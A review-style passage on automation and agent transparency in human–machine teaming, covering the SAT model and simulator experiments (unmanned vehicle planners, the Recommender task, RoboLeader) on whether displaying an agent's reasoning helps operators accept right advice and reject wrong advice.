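Lyons illustrates the task model with a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. Hovering is normal if the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but something is probably wrong if it is supposed to be returning to base. The same robot might report that its sensors are less reliable in mountains, so that the human team can send a different machine or search on foot. This warning is more useful than an overall reliability figure because people learn from it where to expect errors.

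For the analytical model, Lyons imagines a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. A person who knows this, and knows that someone has compromised the sensors, has a reason to take more manual control even if the robot has not detected the problem.

Much of this overlaps with the SAT model, but Lyons has no separate category for projected outcomes and relies on training as well as displays. People can learn a robot's purpose and methods before they use it, so this information need not take up space on the screen. The Lion Air pilots did not know about MCAS, which would count as a gap in the intentional model. Lyons also warns against relying too much on studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because people who understand the robot thoroughly could respond to it differently.

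The 2018 revision of the SAT model addressed the division of labor and communication from the person to the agent. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues also connected the three levels with loops, because a change in one affects the others. In their example, a vehicle has to visit a tree and a sign. Once it chooses the tree, it considers only the obstacles on that route and predicts that it will arrive. On the way to the sign, it gets stuck in mud. Because its position no longer matches its prediction, it adopts a new goal of getting out. An operator who looked away for a minute could come back to find it pursuing a different goal for different reasons.

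In the revised model, the operator can intervene at any of the three levels by changing the plan, questioning the reasoning or correcting the prediction. This is close to the partial intervention that Woods and Sarter wanted, but the model's version was still largely a proposal. The squad robot's display showed the robot's estimate of what the soldiers were doing, but did not yet have controls for changing the robot's priorities. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues expected two-way communication to preserve the benefits of transparency without giving people too much information, but they had not tested this.

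### What "transparency" refers to

Chen and colleagues define transparency as a quality of an interface, while Bhaskara defines it as the operator's awareness of what an agent is doing and intends to do. Researchers can test whether transparency makes operators more aware only under the first definition, because under the second it does so by definition. The second definition also implies that a display nobody understands is not transparent.

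Other writers emphasize what people can observe from outside. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* describes one of the most common meanings of transparency in robotics research as people being able to observe and predict a system's behavior. A machine that always behaved as people expected could meet this standard without revealing its reasoning.

In some branches of engineering, "transparency" has nearly the opposite meaning. Skraaning and colleagues contrast "seeing-into" transparency, which makes automation visible, with "seeing-through" transparency, which makes it so unobtrusive that people feel they are acting directly on the task. Designers of remote-control systems and computer networks often want the "seeing-through" kind. To avoid confusion, Skraaning and colleagues suggest calling the "seeing-into" kind "apparency", an older term that has not caught on.

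The Boeing 737 MAX shows why the distinction matters. Skraaning and colleagues cite emails between its developers and the regulator as evidence that Boeing deliberately gave MCAS seeing-through transparency, which meant hiding it from the pilots. Hiding MCAS also meant that it was not transparent in the other sense, and *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* calls the accidents a catastrophic failure of transparency.

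### Turning the levels into displays

Even researchers who use the SAT model have built its levels in different ways. Bhaskara compared five studies and found that all of them added the agent's reasoning at the second step but differed in what they added next. Some added predicted outcomes and one added uncertainty. A study of convoy routes added the age of the report behind the agent's recommendation. Participants who had read that there was dense fog ahead also read that the report was an hour old. They had to decide for themselves whether the fog was likely to have cleared.

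*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes how the squad robot's display changed from one study to the next. In the first study, colored panels showed the robot's condition, and map icons for hazards and other influences represented its reasoning. The second study used small pictures to show the robot's current goal, its main motive (such as saving time) and the predicted outcome. Everyone in that study saw the icons for surrounding conditions, which now counted as Level 1. The third study added another row of pictures to show the logic behind each item. If the studies' results differ on the value of showing reasoning, the cause may be the change in what counted as reasoning or the quality of the pictures.

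Skraaning and colleagues thought it was too early to call the model verified or validated. Verification would establish that the displays implement the levels, and validation that the levels have the predicted effects. Without verification, a disappointing result could be due to either the model or the display. Some variation between displays is unavoidable, however. Cha and colleagues point out that a squad that may come under fire needs a display it can read at a glance, whereas someone planning the defense of a base can study more detail. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, also caution that the benefits they found for automation of individual components may not extend to agents.

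Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with transparency because operators would have more to read and interpret. They suggested having the agent do some of the calculations and combining related information in one graphic. But they criticized one icon for combining too much. Its colors and panels showed five kinds of evidence about trust, so users would have to memorize too many combinations and could easily confuse two that looked almost the same.

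Uncertainty is particularly hard to display. A rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, even though the odds improve from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities. They also recommend that military displays give the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people tend to take greater risks to avoid a loss. A 90 percent chance of success is the same as a 10 percent chance of failure, so if the wording changes the decision, the designer is influencing how readily operators accept a plan as well as how well they understand it.

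### When the agent misreads the situation

In the third squad-robot study, the robot sometimes misinterpreted what the soldiers were doing. When they got down to crawl under an obstacle, for example, the robot treated this as a response to incoming fire and began evasive action instead of going around the obstacle. A display can accurately report the robot's resulting goal, reason and expected outcome even when all three depend on a misinterpretation.

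Showing the evidence behind the robot's belief may help. If the display shows that the robot inferred an attack because the soldiers were lying down, an operator who can see the obstacle will probably spot the mistake, but one who depends on the robot's own account of its surroundings has nothing to compare it with. Chen and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that a planner's display must include accurate information about the system's state so that operators can check a plan's assumptions.

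They also want agents to report missing information. This helps when the software can detect a gap, such as an unknown signal strength, but the robot that mistook crawling for taking cover had no gap to report. Displaying uncertainty might not have revealed the problem either, because an agent can assign high confidence to a false belief.

According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), research on transparent agents had until then mostly used agents that made no mistakes. In the multi-vehicle planner experiments, however, the agent's preferred plan was the wrong choice in three of every eight trials, because the operator received reports about weather, roads and other conditions that the agent did not. Those experiments therefore test error detection better, but they also guaranteed operators independent information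 that they may lack in practice.

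## Do operators perform better when automation shows its reasoning?

In most simulator experiments, operators make better decisions when an automated system shows its reasoning, usually without taking longer or finding the work harder. But they often improve only at accepting correct advice, and in some of the best-documented experiments they rejected no more of the wrong advice. Other studies measured only awareness, workload or trust, so their results don't show whether anyone caught an error.

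### What the reviews conclude

Bhaskara reviewed five studies in 2017, all simulations of military tasks. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance. None of the three studies that measured workload found a difference, and response times rose in only one experiment. The value of adding predictions or uncertainty was less clear. In one task, participants chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot, and those who also saw the predicted consequences of each route used more fuel than those who saw only the reasoning. In a study of the squad robot, researchers paused the simulation to ask participants about the robot's status, reasoning and likely future. Seeing predictions improved participants' answers about its reasoning and future, but those who also saw uncertainty did not score reliably better than any other group.

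Only two of the five studies separated responses to wrong advice from responses to right advice. One tested a planner for unmanned vehicles, and the other tested an agent called RoboLeader in a convoy experiment. Showing RoboLeader's reasoning helped operators, but adding an extra detail about that reasoning removed the benefit.

A later review by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues, part of van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, covered 17 articles in which people responded to an agent's proposals, supervised agents or only monitored them. Overall, performance and situation awareness tended to be better with transparency. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, draw a similar conclusion from the reviews and from a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis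 Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. They interpret this evidence as showing that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without requiring more time or effort, in fields including air traffic control, search and rescue, and process control.

Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. According to the summary of a talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, there is little evidence that transparency is a generalizable principle, because different versions of it have produced contradictory results even in similar settings. Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment with 24 people and a machine-learning aid for scheduling maintenance, and found no evidence that showing a rationale improved reliance or performance.

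These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Transparency may help with some tasks and displays and have no effect with others, so an average may depend heavily on which studies it includes. An inconclusive average over ten studies is also weak evidence that transparency has no effect. A larger problem for studying error detection is that "performance" can mean fuel consumption, a score for correct decisions or the share of right advice accepted. Pooling these outcomes cannot show whether operators caught more mistakes, so the individual experiments matter more than the averages.

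### Planning for unmanned vehicles

The most favorable result for error detection comes from Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with help from the planner mentioned earlier. For each mission, the planner offered its preferred plan as Plan A and an alternative as Plan B, and Plan A was wrong in three of every eight trials. Participants chose between the plans by weighing the vehicles' speed, sensor coverage and capabilities against the commander's intent. Before each mission, they received four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant.

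The most basic display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons for preferring Plan A, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed the agent's uncertainties by making a wedge or a vehicle icon transparent and adding a line of text, such as one saying that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain.

According to Bhaskara's account of the results, showing the reasons raised acceptance of right advice from about 76 to 87 percent and rejection of wrong advice from about 55 to 67 percent. Also showing uncertainty raised acceptance of right advice only slightly, to 89 percent, but raised rejection of wrong advice to 81 percent. These averages give a d′, a measure of discrimination, of roughly 0.8 with the basic display, 1.6 with reasons and 2.1 with uncertainty added. Participants therefore became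 much better at telling good plans from bad ones, not simply more compliant or more suspicious. Their response times and workload ratings did not change.

Their trust ratings only partly fit this pattern. Participants who saw the full display trusted the agent's decisions more than those who saw only the plans did, although the agent was wrong equally often either way. Their trust in its analysis of information did not change. Mercado and colleagues had expected no change because the information supporting the agent's recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong.

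Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar task, in which participants defended a base with a team of vehicles. Every display showed the agent's reasoning. Fuller displays added the projected success of each plan, and the fullest also showed the agent's uncertainty. In an early report of the work, participants accepted correct advice least often when they saw only the reasoning and most often when they saw everything, but the report gave no statistics for the difference and no separate figure for rejecting wrong advice. Participants in that report also rated the display with uncertainty lowest for usability, although showing uncertainty had helped most with errors in Mercado and colleagues' experiment.

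### When the display contains the mistake

Researchers at the University of Western Australia developed a task in which participants choose one of two vehicles for a mission. Participants compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect them, with each factor counting for a stated percentage of the decision. Symbols on a map mark conditions such as thunderstorms, which change a vehicle's figures if they lie on its path. An aid called the Recommender does the same calculation and proposes a vehicle, but its calculation is sometimes wrong because it leaves out a relevant condition or adds the wrong amount for one.

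The most transparent display has a bar graph showing every condition the Recommender included and how much it added or subtracted for each. A participant can catch an omission by noticing that a storm on the vehicle's path has no symbol above the bar, and a miscalculation by comparing the number on the graph with the number on the map. This arrangement is close to ideal for checking because the evidence and the machine's reasoning are on the same screen.

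Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people 120 missions each. The Recommender was reliable on 65 percent of missions for half the participants and on 90 percent for the others. Everyone saw the Recommender's final scores, and half of each group also saw how it had calculated them. Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The accuracy judgment was useful because the Recommender could make a mistake too small to change the correct choice, and a participant who rejected its advice because of that mistake would be wrong.

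When the advice was right, seeing the calculation raised the rate of fully correct responses from 88 to 94 percent. A response was fully correct only if the participant accepted the vehicle and also judged the information correctly, so part of the gain may come from better understanding rather than greater acceptance. Without the calculation, people using the less reliable aid scored lower on right advice than people using the more reliable one, but with it the two groups did about equally well.

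Participants did not get better at rejecting wrong advice when they saw the calculation. With the 90 percent aid, they rejected 67 percent of wrong recommendations without the calculation and 65 percent with it. Among those who saw the calculation, users of the less reliable aid rejected 76 percent, so people caught a smaller share of errors when errors were rarer. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that users of the reliable aid looked less closely at the extra information, but they did not track where people looked. The estimate for the reliable aid is also rather imprecise, because each participant saw at most 12 wrong recommendations. The aid made mistakes in only 12 missions, and its advice may still have been correct in some of them.

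Tatasciore and colleagues repeated the comparison with 131 students and a Recommender that was right 75 percent of the time. Each student completed 100 missions with a sparse display, which showed only how the Recommender ranked the three measures by importance, and 100 with the full graph. With the full graph, students made correct decisions about a second faster and rated their workload slightly lower. About half the students also saw on each mission whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident.

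| Experiment | Advice right | What the fuller display added | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | 62.5% | Reasons | 76% → 87% | 55% → 67% |
| Mercado and colleagues | 62.5% | Uncertainty as well as reasons | 87% → 89% | 67% → 81% |
| Gegoff and colleagues | 65% or 90% | How the aid calculated its scores | 88% → 94%, with the information also judged correctly | 67% → 65% in the 90% group |
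| Tatasciore and colleagues, no confidence shown | 75% | Scores and how the aid calculated them | 85% → 91% | 72% → 73% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, confidence shown | 75% | Scores and how the aid calculated them | 87% → 91% | 72% → 73% |

For the students who saw no confidence information, these rates mean that the full graph produced between four and five more correct decisions per 100 missions. Almost all of these came from accepting right advice, while the number of errors caught rose only from 18.0 to about 18.3 out of 25. The students became better at telling right advice from wrong (average d′ rose from 1.79 to 2.18), but they also leaned further towards agreeing (response bias moved from −0.23 to −0.40). Both changes helped them accept right advice, but the two nearly cancelled out when the advice was wrong. The paper's title is correct about overall accuracy, and its conclusion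 includes a warning to designers that transparency may also lead people to over-rely on incorrect advice.

In practice missions without the Recommender, the students chose the right vehicle about 83 percent of the time. When the Recommender gave wrong advice, they were right only 72 or 73 percent of the time, with either display. Wrong advice therefore seems to have led them to choose wrongly in some missions they would have got right alone, and showing the calculation did not prevent this. The comparison is rough because there were only 20 practice missions and the students did them first.

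Information about confidence changed how often students accepted the Recommender's advice but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. They rejected 74 percent of wrong advice when the Recommender was somewhat confident and 64 percent when it was highly confident, but they also accepted less of the right advice when its confidence was lower. The two kinds of mission were equally common, so the effects roughly balanced out over the whole experiment. The full graph did not change this pattern. Tatasciore and colleagues had thought that a warning of low confidence might prompt people to study the graph more carefully, but they found no sign that it did.

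Transparency may also help some people more than others. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) used a similar vehicle task. Transparency made participants with higher attention control more accurate but did not help those with lower attention control. Some operators can therefore gain nothing even when the average gain is a few points.

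### Raising the stakes

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) measured whether people checked the advice of an imperfect automated aid. Participants used the aid to assign unmanned vehicles, and the researchers used payments to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator but lost money for using it, much as checking takes up an operator's time in a control room.

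When the stakes were high, participants verified advice more often and were more likely to reject it if it was wrong. People who saw a more transparent display used the calculator less to check the advice, and their decisions were no more accurate. The display also removed the extra time that people otherwise spent on high-risk decisions.

Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit. That is reasonable if the display showed participants what they would have learned from the calculator, because they then made equally good decisions with less effort. But the calculator lets people check the aid independently, which a display of the aid's own reasoning doesn't. The overall accuracy result also does not rule out that people accepted slightly more right advice and slightly more wrong advice.

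### Navigators, plant operators and pilots

Studies with professionals are more realistic, but they provide less evidence about error detection. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from a system that autonomously steers a ship to avoid collisions and groundings. According to van de Merwe's thesis, the researchers designed the system's display by first observing and interviewing 11 navigators to learn what they need to know when they avoid other ships, and then refining the designs in workshops with five.

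Transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their workload. Tatasciore and colleagues count the experiment among those that support transparency, but also draw from it a warning about decisions that have to be made quickly. None of the three outcomes was broken down by whether the system's advice was right or wrong. A navigator who understands why the system plans to turn to starboard is better equipped to notice a bad turn, but the experiment measured whether navigators understood the plan, not whether they rejected bad ones.

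Skraaning and Jamieson tested transparency in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. Operators benefited when the display exposed the automation of individual components, such as the logic that controls a single piece of equipment. The researchers did not reproduce the benefit for automation that carries out whole procedures. One possible reason, which Tatasciore and colleagues take from the nuclear work, is that making large-scale automation visible can also change who does what in the control room and how the team works together. The crews supervised a plant and stepped in when necessary rather than judging a series of recommendations, so these trials do not provide acceptance and rejection rates either.

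The least favorable recent conclusion comes from *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025). They tested 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. On a computer, the aviators simultaneously watched warning lights, answered radio calls, tracked a moving target and balanced fuel tanks. Software estimated their workload from moment to moment and either suggested automating a task or automated it without asking. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act. The panel also let the aviators adjust some of the software's decisions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more information from the effect of more control.

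Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased workload and reduced situation awareness, and they recommended hiding such information during demanding phases of flight. The averages in their table are less clear-cut. They reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. With the original sign restored, multitasking efficiency was better with the panel (0.76 and 0.83) than without it (0.62 and 0.64). Aviators with the panel also scored higher on questions about what would happen next (0.72 and 0.54, against 0.21 and 0.36). They scored lower on comprehension, especially when the software took over tasks without asking. Ratings on a standard workload questionnaire were close to 60 out of 100 in every condition. On these figures, the panel had mixed effects, and the recommendation to hide it looks premature.

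The experiment could have tested error detection, because the automation performed most of its jobs at about 80 percent and sometimes tuned the radio to the wrong channel. But the researchers did not report how often the aviators noticed these errors. They recorded how long each aviator looked at a job while the software was doing it, and counted less looking as more trust. With automation that makes this many mistakes, less looking could equally be complacency. Aviators watched automated fuel management less when they had agreed to hand it over, but this is hard to call an improvement without knowing what they missed.

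### Why the results are often favorable

Participants in these experiments usually had information about the task that did not come from the agent. Mercado and colleagues' participants had intelligence messages, and the Australian participants had a map showing every storm and its effect. A display of the agent's reasoning gives operators something specific to compare with what they know. If the agent prefers a vehicle for its speed but reports that it can't tell how fog will affect that speed, an operator who has just read about fog knows to question the choice. This is probably why showing uncertainty led participants to reject so many more wrong plans in that experiment.

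The Australian results show that access to independent information is not enough for people to catch errors reliably. Participants could have found every mistake by comparing the graph with the map, but still missed more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations. A difference between the two tasks may explain this. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the supporting information was always true and only the recommendation could be wrong, so reading the display carefully helped people move towards the right answer. In the Recommender task, the display reproduced the aid's mistake. It showed the wrong total and could outline the wrong vehicle's bar in green, so a participant who read it without checking the map would find apparent support for bad advice.

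The same difference would explain why the full graph helped so much when the advice was right. With Tatasciore and colleagues' sparse display, the students had to work out each storm's effect themselves, while the full graph showed them the finished scores. When the Recommender was right, those scores were usually correct, and the students could confirm its choice quickly. Some of the benefit therefore came from having the arithmetic done for them, which is useful but different from better oversight. No experiment here varied the accuracy of the supporting information while holding everything else constant, so this account is a conjecture. The experiments also differed in interfaces, time limits and how often the advice was wrong.

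The form of the display probably matters too. Gegoff and colleagues found that people took an average of 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision when they had more information, rather than 18. They attribute this to their use of icons and graphs, where many earlier studies had used text. The faster times could mean that people checked more efficiently or that they checked less.

### Students, short training and frequent errors

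The experiments with the best measures of error detection had the least experienced participants. Participants in both Recommender studies were between 20 and 21 years old on average, and learned the task from a 20-minute presentation, 20 practice missions and a further briefing on the display. They had no other tasks, whereas a real operator may be answering the radio or following several vehicles at once. Professionals know more about the task and might spot an implausible number sooner, but they might also have learned to trust a system that has worked for years.

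Participants also found out after every mission whether the advice had been right. People quickly learn from such feedback what the aid's mistakes look like, but operators seldom get it so promptly. A planner's poor choice of vehicle may have no visible consequence, or one that appears hours later. Participants also chose between only two plans, so they never had to find a better one themselves.

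The frequency of errors may be the most important difference. The advice was wrong in a quarter of Tatasciore and colleagues' missions and in more than a third of Mercado and colleagues'. Few organizations would keep such a system in service. Researchers need frequent errors because otherwise each participant would see too few to measure, but people expect errors when they are common. Users of the more transparent display caught a lower share of errors with the more reliable version of the Recommender than with the less reliable one, a difference of 11 percentage points. Even an aid that is right 90 percent of the time fails far more often than most equipment that operators supervise.

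Whether an operator improves on the aid's accuracy also depends on how often the aid is wrong. With the full graph, Tatasciore and colleagues' students accepted 91 percent of right advice and rejected 73 percent of wrong advice. At those rates, a person working with an aid that is right 75 percent of the time reaches the correct answer in about 87 percent of cases. But if the aid were right more than about 89 percent of the time, the same person would lower accuracy, because they would reject more good advice than they caught errors. Operators would presumably adapt by accepting more advice, as Gegoff and colleagues' participants did with the more reliable aid. Keeping a person in charge of a very reliable system therefore makes sense mainly where a missed error does far more harm than a needless override. In those settings, rejecting wrong advice matters most, and the Recommender displays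 left that rate almost unchanged.

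## Can more information about an agent's reasoning make operators accept more bad advice?

More information made operators accept more bad advice in one of two experiments with the route-planning agent RoboLeader, described in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Operators who saw the agent's reason for each suggestion accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than operators who saw no reason. But operators who saw both the reason and how old the agent's information was accepted nearly as many as those who saw no reason. In the second experiment, operators knew more about the routes, and showing the reasoning had no clear effect.

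### The convoy task

Participants supervised a convoy of one manned and two unmanned vehicles on a planned route through a simulated town. Icons on a map marked possible hazards, such as dense fog, a roadblock or a sniper, and a commander sent messages indicating whether a hazard was real or had cleared. Whenever the convoy approached a marked area, RoboLeader suggested a detour, which the participant had to accept or reject. A typical wrong suggestion was a detour around a hazard that had already cleared.

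Each participant completed three half-hour missions and received 18 suggestions, 12 right and six wrong. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer the commander's questions, with a new message arriving about every 30 seconds. They had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulation then paused until they made a decision.

Sixty people with an average age of 21 took part in each experiment, 20 for each of three kinds of message. Wright and colleagues call these levels 1 to 3, but they are not the three levels of the SAT model. They differ only in how much of the agent's reasoning they contain, which is Level 2 information in that model. Wright (2016), in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, the dissertation on the same experiments, lists every message. In the first experiment, they took these forms:

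- **No reason:** "Change to convoy path recommended."
- **Reason:** the same line, the activity in the area (such as dense fog) and a recommendation to reroute to avoid it.
- **Reason and time:** the same message with a time of report, such as "TOR: 1", which meant that the agent had received the information an hour earlier.

The most detailed message was therefore only slightly longer than the one before it, and 15 of the 18 messages gave the number as 1. The researchers told participants what the number meant but not how to use it. All three groups could work out the right answer from the map and the commander's messages, without the agent.

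In the first experiment, the only information participants had about the detour was the researchers' assurance that it was at least as safe as the planned route. In the second, the map showed one hazard on the planned route and two on the detour. RoboLeader's reasons were longer, listing all three hazards and marking each as high, medium or low to show how much weight the agent gave it. The most detailed version also gave a time for each hazard.

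### A reason helped, and a time undid much of the benefit

The table shows the average results for each group. The d′ values are rough because they come from these averages rather than from each person's responses.

| Experiment and message | Wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | Right suggestions rejected, of 12 | Correct decisions, of 18 | d′ | Seconds to decide on wrong suggestions | Trust, from 12 to 84 |
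|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 58.6 |
| 1, reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 54.4 |
| 1, reason and time | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 61.6 |
| 2, no reason | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 11.1 | 51.0 |
| 2, reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 51.8 |
| 2, reason and time | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 | 1.3 | 12.3 | 52.0 |

In the first experiment, giving the reason raised error detection from 46 to 81 percent. With the time added, detection was only 56 percent. All three groups accepted more than 90 percent of the correct suggestions, so almost all the benefit of the reason came from catching errors. In the Recommender experiments, by contrast, a fuller display mainly helped people accept correct advice.

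Both differences in wrong acceptances were statistically significant, but the size of the second is uncertain. The data are compatible with adding the time to the messages having caused anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.7 more wrong acceptances out of six. In an earlier paper on this experiment, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) conclude that performance decreased when the agent revealed more. That is too strong for overall accuracy, because the drop in correct decisions, from 15.7 to 14.7, was not significant. The group with the most detailed messages also did no worse than the group with no reasons, so the extra information only removed the benefit of seeing some reasoning.

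The 20 people who saw the time were also split in a way the averages don't show. Six made all 18 decisions correctly, accounting for half of the perfect scores in the experiment. The other 14 accepted, on average, almost four of the six wrong suggestions.

The group that caught the most errors trusted the system least and rated it least usable. The group that saw the time trusted it most, and only the difference in trust between these two groups was significant. A designer who chose among the three messages by asking users which system they trusted or liked would have rejected the one that helped them catch the most errors.

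### When operators knew about the detour

In the second experiment, people accepted few wrong suggestions whichever message they saw, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Participants given no reasons accepted an average of 1.00 wrong suggestions, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment. Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowledge of the surroundings can reduce complacency even when the agent gives no reasons.

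The results for correct suggestions make this hard to believe. Participants who weren't given reasons rejected an average of 3.75 correct suggestions in the second experiment, compared with 0.85 in the first. Their ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones (d′) was almost the same (1.5 and 1.4), but their response bias changed from about −0.8, a strong lean towards accepting, to about 0.2, a slight lean towards rejecting. Knowing about the detour made people more reluctant to accept any suggestion, with little sign that it made them more discerning. They made slightly fewer correct decisions overall.

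Wright and colleagues recognize that the number of wrong acceptances was probably low because the map showed two hazards on the detour and one on the planned route, which gave people more reasons to reject the detour than to take it. They therefore warn that this number is not very informative on its own, and that the study really compares having no information about the detour with having some.

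The same bias may partly explain why reasons did not help. Without them, participants already rejected 83 percent of wrong suggestions, which left little room for improvement. There was plenty of room with right suggestions, but participants rejected about 31 percent of those without reasons and 32 percent with them. Repeating and ranking the hazards on the map apparently did not help people compare the two routes.

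### Complacency, overload or too little to go on

Wright and colleagues count every wrong acceptance as complacent behavior, but the number of errors isn't enough to tell whether someone failed to check, became confused or made a reasonable guess. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) returned to the first experiment with data on where participants had looked on the screen. They conclude that the two groups with many wrong acceptances had different problems. Participants without reasons were probably complacent, while those who saw the time were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information and had trouble using it.

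Eye movements are better evidence of a failure to check than errors are. But an operator can look at a message and still accept the suggestion for many reasons, and the other measurements only weakly support either diagnosis.

Decision times are a poor guide to complacency here. Wright and colleagues treat quick decisions as a possible sign of it. By that standard, the group that saw a reason without a time was the most complacent in the first experiment. They took 6.1 seconds when they accepted a wrong suggestion, compared with about 8 seconds in the other two groups, yet they made this mistake least often. In the second experiment, the researchers interpret longer decisions as difficulty combining the information, and similar times for right and wrong answers as possible complacency. Almost any pattern of times could fit one of these interpretations.

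A questionnaire about people's tendency to be complacent with automation did not predict how many wrong suggestions they rejected in the first experiment. In the second experiment, people with high scores rejected fewer wrong suggestions, but they also rejected more right ones and trusted the agent less. They therefore seem to have had difficulty judging the suggestions, rather than trusting the agent too easily.

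Overload does not easily explain why a single digit had this effect, especially since the simulation paused while participants decided. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who saw the time answered more questions about their surroundings correctly than those who saw only the reason. They also reported less time pressure and frustration, though neither difference met the stricter significance threshold the researchers used for individual parts of the questionnaire. Wright and colleagues suspect that participants who saw the time were neglecting the route decisions to watch the cameras, which would be closer to complacency than to overload.

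The second experiment tested the overload account more directly. The researchers predicted that people with the most detailed messages would accept more wrong suggestions than in the first experiment, since they had much more to read. Instead they accepted fewer, 1.50 compared with 2.65. This counts against the idea that the amount of information was the problem, although the general reluctance to accept detours could have hidden an effect of overload.

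Participants may also have lacked good grounds for overruling the agent, which Wright and colleagues mention in their introduction as an unresolved question from earlier research on RoboLeader. Suppose the commander reports that the fog has cleared, and RoboLeader then recommends a detour without giving a reason. The operator cannot tell whether the agent is still reacting to the fog or has other information. The researchers have also said that the detour is at least as safe as the planned route, so accepting it seems to carry little risk. That decision isn't unreasonable, even though the scoring treats it as an error.

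When RoboLeader gives fog as its reason for a detour and the fog has already cleared, participants can be sure the detour is no longer justified. This would explain why the reason helped so much even though it only repeated an icon on the map. Participants would have known from it which of the commander's messages to compare with the suggestion.

The time of report may have brought the doubt back. An operator could take "TOR: 1" to mean that the agent's information was recent and therefore reliable, which favors accepting the detour, or that it was an hour old and the commander's latest message should replace it, which favors rejecting the detour. Different interpretations would also account for the split between the six people with perfect scores and the other 14. This is a conjecture, since the experiment did not establish how each person understood the number, but Wright and colleagues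 acknowledge that the time may have seemed ambiguous and that people may have used it differently depending on their experience.

On this account, an added detail helps when it is clear what operators should do with it. The uncertainty display that helped Mercado and colleagues' participants catch errors showed which factor was in doubt, whereas operators who see a time of report have to work out whether it matters.

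### After people have seen a robot make a mistake

When people see an agent make a mistake, further explanation does little to change the effect on their opinion of it. The Army Research Laboratory describes a later study by Julia Wright, Jessie Chen and Shan Lakhmani that used the squad robot that sometimes misread what its soldiers were doing. Participants watched the team in a simulation and rated the robot. The robot always gave its action, the reason for it and the expected outcome, and in some trials it also showed the logic behind its decisions.

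After participants saw the robot make an error, they rated it as less reliable, even if it made no more errors and whether or not it showed its logic. The ratings slowly recovered, but participants remained less confident in their own assessments than people who had never seen an error. They also trusted the robot less and considered it less intelligent, likable and safe. Showing more of its reasoning increased trust only when the robot was gathering or filtering information.

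Participants only watched and rated, so the study can't show whether their lower trust would have helped them catch the next error or only made them reject more of the robot's decisions, including correct ones.

### Six wrong suggestions and one extra detail

The evidence that more information can make operators accept more bad advice comes mainly from one comparison between two groups of 20 people. Each person saw only six wrong suggestions, so a single decision changed that person's error-detection score by 17 percentage points. A few unusually deferential people in one group could have produced much of the difference. Wrong acceptances also rose from 0.90 to 1.50 in the second experiment when participants saw the times, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

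The second experiment differed from the first in its map, the length of its messages and the number of reasons to reject a detour, and it added the weights for each hazard. If the time of report had less effect there, any of these changes could be responsible. Wright and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two experiments and applying the results to other people.

The only decision tested in both experiments was whether to accept a detour. RoboLeader suggested one every time, so the experiments cannot show whether operators would notice when an agent failed to recommend a necessary change. As in the other simulator experiments, errors were unusually common, at a third of all suggestions.

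The conclusion that people can have too much transparency also depends on a single kind of extra detail, the time of report. A follow-up could test whether ambiguity was the problem by giving every participant the time of report but telling only half how to weigh it against the commander's messages. If the instructions restored the benefit of seeing the agent's reason, the remedy would be to make the time easier to interpret rather than hide it.

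## What did experiments with explained machine-learning predictions find?

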